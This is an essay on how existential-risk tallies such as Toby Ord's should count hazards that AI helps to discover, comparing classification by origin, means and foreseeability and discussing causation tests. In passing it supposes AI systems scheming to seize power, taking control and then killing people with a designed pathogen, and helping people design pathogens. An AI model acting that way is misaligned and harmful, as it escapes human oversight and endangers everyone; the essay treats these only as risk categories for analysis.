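# How existential risk tallies should count hazards that AI helps to discover

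## What an existential risk tally lists, and what Ord's rows cover

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but Ord also includes a global collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia that people cannot escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar idea in a 2003 paper, quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. He wrote of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

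Ord sets a high bar for collapse. In an interview about the book, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he says the Black Death killed about a third of the people in Europe without ending civilisation even there. By collapse he means that no civilisation is left anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. A collapse is unrecoverable if the survivors are more likely to die out than to rebuild civilisation.

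A tally is a list of sources of existential risk with a probability for each over a stated period. Each entry is a row. Ord's tally, Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, covers the next hundred years, and Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, knew of no other single source of estimates nearly as comprehensive. Four rows carry almost all of it ("anthropogenic" means human-made):

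| Row in Ord's table | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total for the whole table | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The rest are small: 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes, 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, and 1 in a billion for stellar explosions. (The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than the total.)

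The risks in the natural rows are tiny because *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. This argument can't limit the human-made rows because industrial technology is only a couple of centuries old, and Ord says that a record this short is compatible with a risk of 50% per century. Ord therefore had to rely on judgement for the rows where a discovery made with AI might belong.

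### How Ord means his numbers

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep these subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, and that he does not expect readers to feel compelled to accept the same number after reading his few pages on each risk. He gave numbers anyway because a "serious" risk might mean one in a million or something much higher, and he thought it almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing which.

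In the table's caption Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For the unforeseen row, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and the upper end equals his central estimate for AI. Aird thinks even this margin is too narrow, and that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate for most of these risks. The largest rows could not be a hundred times higher, since no probability exceeds one, but they could be a hundred times lower. Aird seems right, and Ord allows a wider margin in conversation than in the caption. He says that somebody who put the AI risk at 2% would not be far from his own view, because in an area this uncertain a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five.

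AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of a 2024 essay, raises a harsher objection. It argues that a probability has no authority of its own, that estimates of existential risk from AI come from no validated model, and that policymakers should not treat them like ordinary forecasts. This is mostly a fair description of Table 6.1, but what each row covers still matters. If two people both write 1 in 30 beside "engineered pandemics", but one includes pathogens that an AI system designed and the other counts those in the AI row, they are estimating different risks.

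Ord's 1 in 6 also takes humanity's response into account. He expects that, as AI and biotechnology mature, near misses and plain signs of their power will push people to act. If the world went on mostly ignoring these risks, his figure would be about 1 in 3. He prefers 1 in 6 as his main estimate because it is his best guess about what will happen, whereas the 1 in 3 depends on "business as usual", which is hard to define.

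### What the AI figure measures

Ord built his 10% from two judgements. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. Given that they do, he gives an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves 20% for losing control:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% matches what Ord considers the typical view of AI experts, and surveys of the public give about the same figure. He has no survey for the 20%. He points out that people who work on aligning AI with human values find it extremely difficult, and he asks why anybody should be much more than 80% confident that they will succeed. His reasoning draws on an analogy with humanity's position among the animals. Humans decide what happens to blackbirds and orangutans because humans have greater cognitive abilities, and a more capable system could put humans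 in the orangutan's position.

An existential catastrophe does not require anyone to die. Ord explicitly does not claim AI as an extinction risk. A system that went badly wrong might keep people around, perhaps because they interest it, but they would still lose their future. He therefore dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later or never. For an asteroid, that is the last moment at which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. For climate change, it is the point of no return, which may come centuries before the worst effects.

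The dating rule settles some hard cases. Suppose an AI system takes control of the world in 2070 and twenty years later kills everybody with a pathogen it designed. Ord's rule dates the catastrophe to 2070, so it belongs in the AI row whatever the system discovered afterwards. Similarly, if disaster becomes unavoidable within the hundred years because of a discovery, that discovery counts in full, even if the disaster itself comes later.

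An AI system could help a laboratory find something lethal while being less capable than humanity overall and staying under human control. Such a system would add nothing to the 50%, because it is not more intelligent than humanity, or to the 20%, because it has not taken control of anything. Ord told his interviewers that he would worry much less about AI if it turned out to be a question-answering system that nobody could or would turn into an agent. That is sensible as a view about losing control. But scientists could learn how to make something dangerous from a system that only answers questions, and the sum above has no term for that risk.

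### Aird's doubt about the row

Ord's arithmetic suggests a narrow row. His text is looser, and Aird, who could find no precise definition of "unaligned AI" in the book, lists five kinds of trouble that the words might take in:

1. AI systems that do not even try to follow their operators' instructions or values, such as a system that schemes to seize power;
2. systems that do try, and make catastrophic mistakes;
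3. systems that faithfully serve an operator whose aims are malicious or power-hungry, which many people would call misuse;
4. systems that serve the values humanity thinks it has, where those differ from what people truly value or should value;
5. systems without goals of their own that do structural harm as a by-product of their ordinary function, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

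Most of Ord's discussion is about an AI system seizing power. He also notes that the builders of a system may be trying to win wars or maximise profits. Later he mentions a slow slide into a future that AI controls, and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He calls these "other threats" but does not say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

Aird sees three possibilities: the 1 in 10 covers all five kinds of trouble, it covers some and the rest are negligible, or it covers some and the rest are substantial but Ord gave no estimate for them. The second is hard to reconcile with a table whose smallest entry is 1 in a billion, because a risk would have to be minute to be left out as negligible. Aird tentatively thinks that at least the first four kinds may each contribute a good deal, so if the 1 in 10 covers only some kinds, there is reason to be more concerned about AI than that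 figure suggests.

Even on its widest reading, the list does not clearly cover dangerous discoveries made in good faith. It covers malicious discovery well enough, since a cult that asks an obedient system for a weapon is misusing it. But suppose chemists who mean no harm ask an AI system a question, and the correct answer turns out to be a cheap way to kill on a global scale. The system did what its operators wanted and made no mistake. One could stretch the fourth or fifth item to fit this case, but Aird did not write the list with discoveries in mind.

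### The "other" and "unforeseen" rows

Ord's "other anthropogenic risks" include dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, "back contamination" (microbes brought back to Earth from planets people explore), aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. He puts the combined risk from these five at 1 in 50, an average of 1 in 250 each, which is four times his figure for nuclear war. This surprised Aird, who infers that Ord must consider some of the five, perhaps dystopias and nanotechnology, much riskier than nuclear war and climate change.

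Unlike those five, the unforeseen row is an allowance for human-made risks that nobody has named yet. Ord argues for it on the last page of the chapter on future risks. Rowe (2024), in a review, picks out the central thought experiment, in which scientists in 1930 list the existential risks of the next hundred years and miss most of the ones in Ord's book. According to Ord's note to the passage, physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and genetic engineering came in the 1960s. In 1930 nobody had built a computer, and scientists gave no serious thought to AI and its dangers until the 1950s. The idea of human-made global warming goes back to 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk in the 1980s.

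Another review, Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020), describes the book's most disturbing news as the fact that the discovery of new existential risks has not yet slowed down. Ord made a similar point more casually in the interview, where he suggested that somebody should plot the risks against the dates of their discovery and said he saw no particular signs that people were running out of risks to discover.

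All this supports a substantial allowance, but it does not produce the figure 1 in 30, and Ord does not claim that it does. When his interviewers asked about the number, he said it is not lower because forecasters 50 or 100 years ago would have found today's main risks very hard to predict. He admitted that he had less of a defence for why it is not higher. Arden Koehler suggested that a hundred years is a short period, and Ord thought that could be right. He added that there is a decent chance humanity will start managing its risks responsibly during the century, which would reduce risks from every cause, known or not.

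Robert Wiblin then asked what is left over if the AI row covers computers, the pandemic row covers the life sciences, and the nuclear row covers physics. If the rows are that broad, almost anything dangerous that AI might discover in biology already has a place, and the unforeseen row can be small. If "engineered pandemics" means only the kinds of pathogen that people could imagine in 2020, the unforeseen row has to cover much more. Its right size depends on how broadly one reads the other rows, which Ord does not specify.

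Ord's named rows include some unforeseen dangers. Militaries had nuclear weapons for 38 years before anybody suggested nuclear winter, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his concern about nuclear war is mainly with effects of this kind that nobody has modelled. Rowe quotes a similar worry from Ord's writing, that pressure on the environment may have "some as yet unknown consequence that would threaten our survival". In both cases Ord counts the unknown mechanism in the row for its known source. He seems to do this habitually, though he never states it as a rule.

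### What Ord has revised since

Ord revisited the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, while the picture was mixed for both pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers, saying that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far. He did not mention the unforeseen row, and in a podcast from The Generalist he still put the total risk for the century at roughly one in six. His 2020 estimate of 1 in 30 for the unforeseen row therefore appears to stand.

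In the talk, Ord discusses AI's contribution to biology under pandemics. He notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote the book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since produced 200 million. He says AlphaFold poses no direct existential risk, but faster progress in biology may open up new risks faster and leave less time to prepare for them. He also expects language models to widen the pool of people able to make a catastrophic pathogen, unless developers remove those abilities. His section on AI covers the shift from game-playing agents to language models, the race between companies, and governance. There he observes that language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he concentrated on in the book does not directly apply to them.

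This could be a decision to count AI-designed pathogens as pandemics, or just a convenient order for a talk, and it would not help with a hazard from a field that has no row. Ord's table doesn't classify risks by a single principle. He names "engineered pandemics" after the thing that does the damage and "unaligned AI" after the agent that takes control. Dystopias are a kind of outcome, radical experiments are an activity, and "unforeseen" describes what the list's author knew. Ord also uses the term "risk factor" for things, such as great-power war, that make other catastrophes more likely, and AI's help with discovery might be one. A new weapon that scientists find with the help of AI could fit several of these descriptions, and Ord gives no rule for choosing between them.

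## Three ways to classify a hazard that AI helped to discover

Suppose a family budget has one line for holidays, one for the car and one for unexpected costs, and the car breaks down on holiday. The repair bill fits all three lines, and the family can argue about it until somebody decides which line comes first. Ord's table has the same problem with an AI-discovered hazard, meaning a dangerous technology or piece of knowledge that AI found, or helped people to find sooner. There are three ways to count one:

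- Counting by origin places the hazard in the row of whatever led to it, which here is AI.
- Counting by means places it in the row of the technology that does the damage.
- Counting by foreseeability places it in the unforeseen row if nobody had named it when the author made the tally.

In the family's budget, the holiday is the bill's origin and the car is its means. The third line depends on what the family knew in January.

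The three classifications are based on different questions. If an AI system designs a pathogen in 2035, then AI led to the hazard, biology does the damage, and someone who wrote a tally in 2020 might never have heard of anything like it. All of this can be true at once, so a dispute about whether the pathogen is "really" an AI risk may not be factual.

The word "risk" adds to the confusion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. People call bioterrorism an existential risk in the first sense and careless AI development an existential risk in the second. Every row of a tally has a probability, but its name can refer to either an event or a cause.

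Unlike origin and means, foreseeability depends on when the tally is written, not on the hazard itself. Two people who write tallies ten years apart can disagree about whether the same pathogen is unforeseen, and both can be right. Nobody could build a whole tally on foreseeability either, because it only picks out the hazards for the unforeseen row and leaves the rest unsorted.

A tally with an AI row, a pandemic row and an unforeseen row therefore needs a rule about which takes precedence if each hazard is to appear in exactly one row. One option is to try the named rows first and put whatever is left in the unforeseen row. Another is to check first whether anybody had foreseen the hazard, and use the named rows only if somebody had. A weapon that nobody had imagined before AI found it could go in the AI row under the first rule, but would go in the unforeseen row under the second.

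### Six cases

The table below applies the three ways of counting to six cases. It assumes a tally from 2020 with rows like Ord's, and that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the tally's period.

| Case | By origin | By means | By foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An AI system seeking control invents a weapon and uses it | AI | The weapon's row, if it has one | Foreseen, since people had already named AI takeover, even if the weapon is new |
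| B. People use AI to design a pathogen, a class already in the tally | AI | Engineered pandemics | Foreseen |
| C. AI finds a kind of hazard nobody had named, and people misuse it | AI | No row fits | Unforeseen, unless it is enough to have named AI as the source |
| D. AI finds something people would have found five years later | AI, though AI only brought it forward | The technology's row, whoever found it | Depends on whether anybody had named it by 2020 |
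| E. AI finds and publishes a hazard, and people use it years later without AI | AI, at several removes | The technology's row | Unforeseen if nobody had named it by 2020, but foreseen in a tally made after publication |
| F. Human scientists name a new hazard after 2020 | Human research | Depends on how broad the rows are | Unforeseen in this tally, foreseen in a later one |

Counting by means gives an odd result in case A if the weapon is a pathogen, because an AI takeover is then listed under pandemics. One could answer that the AI system does the damage and the pathogen is only its tool, which seems right, since the system chose the target. But in case B people chose the target, so by the same reasoning they would be the means, and no tally has a row for people. Anyone who counts by means therefore has to decide whether an agent can be a means. The sensible answer is probably that an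 AI agent can be and a person can't, because only the AI agent has a row.

In case D, AI led to the hazard, but the world would have had it five years later anyway. Whether to blame AI depends on the comparison, and the usual starting point is whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI (the but-for test). Counting by means avoids this difficulty because the technology does the same damage whoever found it. The same is true in case E, where governments might even have banned the AI system before anyone uses its discovery.

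### Mirror life

Mirror life is a real example of case F. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Science* (*Confronting risks of mirror life*) about organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. Mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that people could build them within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, their own analysis persuaded them of the danger.

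Nobody has made a mirror organism, so there are no observations of how one behaves. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers cautioned that the mirrored structure could also make some kinds of infection harder. The probability of a catastrophe is very uncertain, but the case still illustrates how the three ways of counting work.

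Mirror life shows that the classification depends on what "named" means. Scientists had thought of the organism well before 2024, and some wanted to make it, but a paper that year gave the first prominent warning that it could be disastrous. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, finds that few people outside specialist circles know about mirror life and that governments have not yet set out a policy response. A biosecurity expert writing a tally today would list it, but someone from another field might leave it out and unknowingly cover it with the allowance for unforeseen risks. A fair standard is to count a hazard as foreseen if the tally's author could have found a published warning by looking. The 2024 paper therefore makes mirror life a foreseen hazard for anyone writing a tally now.

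If hazards are classified by means, the right row for mirror life is just as unclear. A mirror bacterium could count as an engineered pandemic, since people would build it and it could infect people, or as environmental damage, since it might also disrupt ecosystems beyond repair. It could also go with the "most radical scientific experiments" in Ord's "other" row. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, in Homeland Security Newswire, presents the strategy of a second group at RAND. The group argues that earlier crises such as pandemics do not compare with mirror life, and warns that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. If the group is right, mirror life is closest to a radical experiment, and a new tally might well give it a row of its own.

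The origin assigned to mirror life could change too. According to a summary in the Straits Times article, which the newspaper labels as AI-generated, progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer. kz24.news reports that The Economist supports limits on AI systems that might help with the research. If AI eventually solved the hardest steps, humans would have thought of the hazard and AI would have made it possible. A tally that counts by origin therefore needs to specify whether "led to" means thinking of a hazard or making it possible. Making it possible seems the better criterion, because an idea that nobody can carry out does no damage.

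### What surveys of AI risk include

Most published surveys of AI risk lean towards classifying hazards by origin. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sort the dangers into four sources: malicious use, an AI race between companies or nations, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs that people fail to control. Bioterrorism is the first topic under malicious use, so they count case B as an AI risk, whereas Ord discussed AI's help with pathogens under pandemics in his 2024 talk. They also allow for case C, writing that their examples are only the ones they can foresee and that AIs could also help to create dangerous technology that "we cannot presently imagine", which would add to the risk from malicious use.

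More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, but it counts models that predict the structures of many kinds of biological molecules as general-purpose. It sorts risks into three categories: misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment. Biological and chemical weapons come under misuse. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anybody's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly, comes under malfunctions. Cases A and B are therefore both AI risks under this scheme, but of different kinds.

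People who survey AI risk naturally collect everything that AI contributes to, and they don't have to decide how a pandemic specialist should classify the same pathogen. Bengio and colleagues state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Such categories do no harm in a survey of mechanisms, but they would be a mistake in a tally, where the author adds up the rows and any overlap makes the total too large.

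However, both surveys classify hazards mainly by whether AI is involved when somebody prepares or carries out the harm, which is narrower than counting by origin. Bengio and colleagues define misuse as people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm, and Hendrycks and colleagues define malicious use in much the same way. In case E, the people who cause the harm read about the hazard in a publication years after AI found it, and they don't use AI themselves. Taken literally, both definitions leave them out. They also leave out the chemists from the previous section who ask an AI system an innocent question, if somebody else later misuses the published answer without AI's help. One could stretch the remark about unimagined technology to cover these cases, but it comes in a passage about malicious actors with AI tools. Somebody who wants case E in the AI row should therefore say so.

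### Counting by origin

Counting by origin is attractive mainly because it shows when many hazards share a source. Suppose AI leads to ten new hazards in ten fields over the next century, each with a 0.1% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Listed in separate rows, each looks as small as nuclear war does in Ord's table. Together they come to about 1%, and one change to AI could reduce them all. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Such measures could work even against hazards that nobody has named, which a vaccine generally can't do.

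Classifying hazards by origin is difficult because origins go back a long way. AI came out of computer science, which came out of mathematics and engineering. *Extinction of the human species*, a paper on what could kill everybody, traces nuclear bombs to a century of developments in science and technology, and predicts that further breakthroughs will bring more devastating weapons. That is true, but tracing every hazard back as far as possible would put all the human-made ones in a single row called "science", and the tally would be of little use.

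The best reply is to stop at a link in the chain that somebody could change without changing everything else. Nobody can stop science, and hardly anybody wants to. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can do it and governments can regulate those that do. This seems a good enough reason to stop at AI, but it means the right place to stop depends on who will use the tally. An official who oversees companies that sell synthetic DNA might reasonably stop at those companies instead.

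This reply will get weaker as AI spreads through research. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents that review literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. Once most laboratories use such agents, most discoveries will involve some AI, and the AI row will contain most of the hazards that would otherwise go in the science row. Counting by origin therefore needs a threshold for how much AI help is enough. Bengio and colleagues also mention AI "co-scientists" that rediscovered findings people had already made but not published. This is like case D with the five years reduced to zero, and it would be strange to credit AI with the discovery.

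Some discoveries reveal a danger that already exists. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens 2020) distinguishes unrecognized risks that are possible today from risks that will become possible only with future technology. Nuclear winter was a risk of the first kind for almost forty years. The scientists who noticed it didn't cause it, and if an AI system noticed a similar danger in something people already do, a tally shouldn't count that danger under AI. The system would probably have made everyone safer. But if someone has to bring the danger about on purpose, the discovery can supply the knowledge they lacked. Counting by origin therefore suits hazards that AI makes possible or puts within reach of people who would use them, but not hazards that already threatened everyone.

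### Counting by means

Most people who defend against catastrophes already organize their work by the means of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that biological risks, "whether AI-enabled or not", can probably be reduced at least partly through better biosecurity, such as cutting the spread of pathogens indoors, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and safer laboratories. These measures don't depend on who designed the pathogen. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who classify bioterrorism as an AI risk, begin their suggestions for reducing malicious use with biosecurity.

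The means is also easier to establish afterwards. Investigators can identify the pathogen behind an outbreak without knowing which software its makers used or whether somebody would have thought of it five years later.

But counting hazards by means hides their common source. The ten hazards in the example would go into ten rows with no mention of AI, and the AI row would contain little besides AI systems taking control. A reader could conclude that an obedient system that is good at finding weapons adds nothing to existential risk. To prevent this, the author can note in each row how much AI contributes to it. AI would then count as a risk factor in Ord's sense. The pathogen would stay under pandemics, and AI regulators could see from the note what they could prevent. This solves the problem for hazards that have a row, as long as somebody can estimate AI's contribution.

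Case C is harder because the tally has no row for it. A list of means will always need a row for hazards that don't fit the others. Dickens wondered whether someone could write a complete taxonomy of existential risks and show that the known ones cover it. He tried but gave up after about a dozen categories at the level of "extinction via global loss of motivation to reproduce". Categories this coarse are no guide to where a risk comes from or how likely it is, and he thought a taxonomy with enough detail would be too large to manage.

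Some catastrophes may have no single means. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Counting by means would classify this catastrophe by the final shock. If the shock was a banking crisis, the collapse would be counted under banking, even though earlier banking crises did not end civilisation. Counting by origin handles this case much better, because the disruptions that made the collapse possible came from AI.

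### Counting by foreseeability

The unforeseen-risk allowance is an estimate of the risk from hazards that a tally's author cannot describe, and checking it requires counting the surprises. If the author moves each new hazard into the AI row or the pandemic row as soon as somebody names it, and then judges the old allowance by what is left, the allowance can never turn out to be too small, however many surprises there have been. Counting by foreseeability avoids this problem by keeping a record of the surprises, and on Ord's 2020 table mirror life should count as one in the first five years. One warning can't show whether Ord's allowance of 1 in 30 was a good estimate, particularly when nobody knows how dangerous mirror life would be, but several decades of such records would be informative.

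Records would help because people disagree widely about the size of the allowance. Dickens points out that Pamlin and Armstrong, in a 2015 report on threats to civilisation, gave "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1% over a century. That was ten times their figure for synthetic biology, but Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 33 times as high as their 0.1%. Few others had given any number. The idea of a row for this allowance is older than the 2015 report. A comment under Dickens's essay quotes Bostrom calling for a "catch-all category" in 2002.

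However, a hazard no longer belongs in this row once someone has identified it. Mirror life belongs in the unforeseen row of a tally from 2020 but not in one from 2026, even though the bacteria are still hypothetical. If Ord published a new table that again gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, that figure would no longer include mirror life, but someone comparing the two tables might think nothing had changed.

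Adding a date to the label solves this problem. "Unforeseen as of 2020" will always be true of mirror life, and an author can keep the old tally for checking forecasts while writing a new one for current use. But the dated label doesn't help much in deciding what to do or who should do it. The RAND researchers want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers to prevent mirror life before the first organism exists. That requires knowing which experiments lead towards it and who might try them, whether or not the hazard would have surprised somebody in 2020.

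### When people foresee the source but not the hazard

In case C, the tally's author knew that AI might discover something dangerous but had no idea what. It is unclear whether this counts as foresight. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that there may not be many truly unknown risks, because some of Ord's categories are broad enough to cover much of what could happen. He added that those categories could still contain more specific risks that nobody has thought about, such as new ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. On this view, the hazard in case C was foreseen. Ord takes a similar approach to nuclear war, counting its unknown effects in the nuclear row.

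This view makes foresight too easy. Scientists in 1930 knew that physicists would keep making discoveries, and some may have expected a few to be dangerous, but they didn't foresee the atomic bomb. "AI will discover something terrible" is hardly more specific than "physics will discover something terrible", and it gives people little to prepare for. People could restrict AI systems, but they couldn't develop a treatment, design a detector or ban an ingredient.

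Suppose AI takes over more and more research, until it has a part in nearly every new technology. If naming AI as the source were enough to make a hazard foreseen, nearly every future hazard would qualify, and the unforeseen-risk allowance would shrink almost to nothing. But nobody would know any more about those technologies than before. It seems better to call a hazard unforeseen when nobody had named that kind of hazard, even if everybody had named AI.

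This still doesn't determine where the probability of case C should go, because an author can deliberately include an allowance for unknown discoveries in the AI row. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to think of AI risk this way, though they give no number for it. Whether an author has done this depends on how they arrived at the AI figure. Ord's calculation has no term for an obedient system that finds a new kind of weapon for someone else to use. Unless he had such cases in mind without writing them down, case C can only go in the unforeseen row of his table, even though he knew AI was coming.

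## Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe

Counting hazards by origin requires a rule for when AI "led to" a catastrophe. Forecasters need the same rule to estimate the risk from AI, and a few have written theirs down. One careful attempt comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that some were experts on such threats and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

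Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives the headline question as the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. This wording does not define "cause". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study of which forecasting questions are most informative, required AI to be "a proximate cause" of the fall below 5,000. The "a" allows for other causes besides AI, but "proximate" also needs explaining.

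The definition in the tournament's question on nuclear weapons can serve as a model for AI. Nuclear weapons are a proximate cause if the catastrophe would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement within the year before it. Forecasters also had a rule of thumb, which was to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the catastrophe would have been almost as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause. Deaths from the explosions and from a nuclear winter both count.

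The XPT's definition combines two requirements that lawyers usually keep apart. CALI's *Negligence*, from a casebook on American tort law, presents the but-for test as the first test of causation in fact. Under this test, the defendant's carelessness caused the injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Proximate cause is a further requirement, which the casebook treats as a matter of policy. It stops people from being liable for everything that follows from their actions. The one-year window in the XPT's definition sets a similar limit.

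### The nuclear test with AI in it

In case B, people use AI to design a pathogen. If the AI system had crashed on the first day, a group of novices would probably have given up, so AI caused the catastrophe. Experienced virologists might only have needed two more months, in which case AI didn't cause it. The novices' case could also fail the test if more than a year passed between the AI system's help and the release, which is plausible because they would still have to make the pathogen. The one-year window suits nuclear weapons, which do their damage when people use them, but AI contributes earlier, at the design stage.

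Case C, where AI finds a kind of hazard nobody had named, passes most easily. If no human scientist was close to the discovery, there would have been no catastrophe without AI. The case fails only if the people who misuse the discovery wait until the window has closed.

In case D, AI finds a hazard in 2035 that people would have found in 2040. Suppose a cult wants to kill everybody and lacks only the means. It strikes in 2036, but without AI it could not have struck until 2041. AI caused the catastrophe if we ask whether it would otherwise have happened that year. But a tally covers a century, so it seems more natural to ask whether the catastrophe would otherwise have happened that century. In that case, AI caused it only if the five-year delay would have prevented it. By 2041 somebody might have developed a treatment, or the police might have caught the cult.

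Most hazards don't have a cult waiting for them. Suppose instead that the hazard carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in every year after its discovery. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then:

- with discovery in 2035, 1 − 0.999^65, or about 6.3%;
- with discovery in 2040, 1 − 0.999^60, or about 5.8%.

AI adds about half a percentage point, nearly all of it from catastrophes before 2040, because after that the world would have known about the hazard anyway. Putting the whole 6.3% in the AI row because AI made the discovery would greatly overstate AI's effect.

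The one-year window excludes case E, in which AI publishes a hazard and people use it years later without AI. This seems wrong if nobody would otherwise have had the idea. If two groups caused catastrophes with the same published recipe, one after eleven months and the other after thirteen, only the first would count as caused by AI. Dating the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, as Ord does, wouldn't usually help, because publishing a recipe seldom makes disaster unavoidable.

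Some limit is still necessary, since origins go back so far. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that lawyers have been too quick to treat proximity as merely a matter of policy. Abrams thinks some causes of an event really are nearer to it than others. If so, one could measure nearness by the number of steps between cause and effect rather than the time. In case E, the attackers read what AI found and then use it, so the chain is short however long they wait. Counting steps seems the better measure for knowledge, since a recipe still works just as well years later.

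### When a backup is waiting

Case D is an example of what philosophers call pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so by the but-for test she didn't break it, which is plainly wrong.

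One reply is to describe the event more precisely, by including when it happened. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so she did cause it to shatter when it did. The "this year" comparison in case D works the same way. However, anything that affects the timing then counts as a cause. If a regulator delays an AI system by a month and that delays the catastrophe by a month, the regulator counts as one of its causes.

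In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed tracing causation through a chain of steps. Suppose human researchers drop the problem once AI has solved it. The cult's weapon depends on AI's result, and the catastrophe depends on the weapon, because by then nobody else is about to build one. For Lewis, this chain is enough to make AI a cause, even though the catastrophe would have happened without AI. His proposal works when the first cause stops the backup early, but it has trouble with the bottle example, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks.

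Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who model causation with equations, handle the bottle case by holding fixed what actually happened to the backup. Billy's rock hit nothing. If we keep that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy broke it. Likewise, human researchers in case D did not make the discovery. If we keep that fact and remove AI, the catastrophe does not happen.

Under all three replies, AI is a cause in case D, which probably fits the ordinary meaning of "cause". But people use a tally to decide what to do. If human researchers were only a month behind, restricting AI would have delayed the discovery by a month, and a reader who saw the hazard in the AI row would expect a much longer delay. The but-for test gives a strange answer about Suzy because it measures the difference she made. For a tally, the difference AI made is more useful to know than whether AI was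 a cause.

The backup can also be another AI system. Several companies offer models with similar abilities, so if the cult's model had failed, the cult could have switched to a competitor's. Someone who applied the XPT's rule of thumb to the cult's model alone would conclude that it caused nothing, and would reach the same conclusion about every other model. So for a row called "AI", the comparison has to remove every AI system that could have done the job. A company that wants to know what its own model contributes needs a narrower comparison that removes only that model.

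### When two causes are each enough

In overdetermination, two causes both contribute to an outcome that either would have produced alone. The textbook example is two fires that start separately, merge, and burn down a house. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

American courts often avoid this problem by asking whether each fire was a "substantial factor". Weigand (2019) describes how courts and litigants came to see this test as an improvement on the but-for test, or a necessary substitute for it, in any case with several causes. According to Varsity Tutors, a study site, the American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of tort law still keeps the but-for test as the default, with a limited exception for multiple sufficient causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a more exact rule, under which something is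 a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough for the result. Each fire forms such a set with dry timber and a supply of air, so both count as causes.

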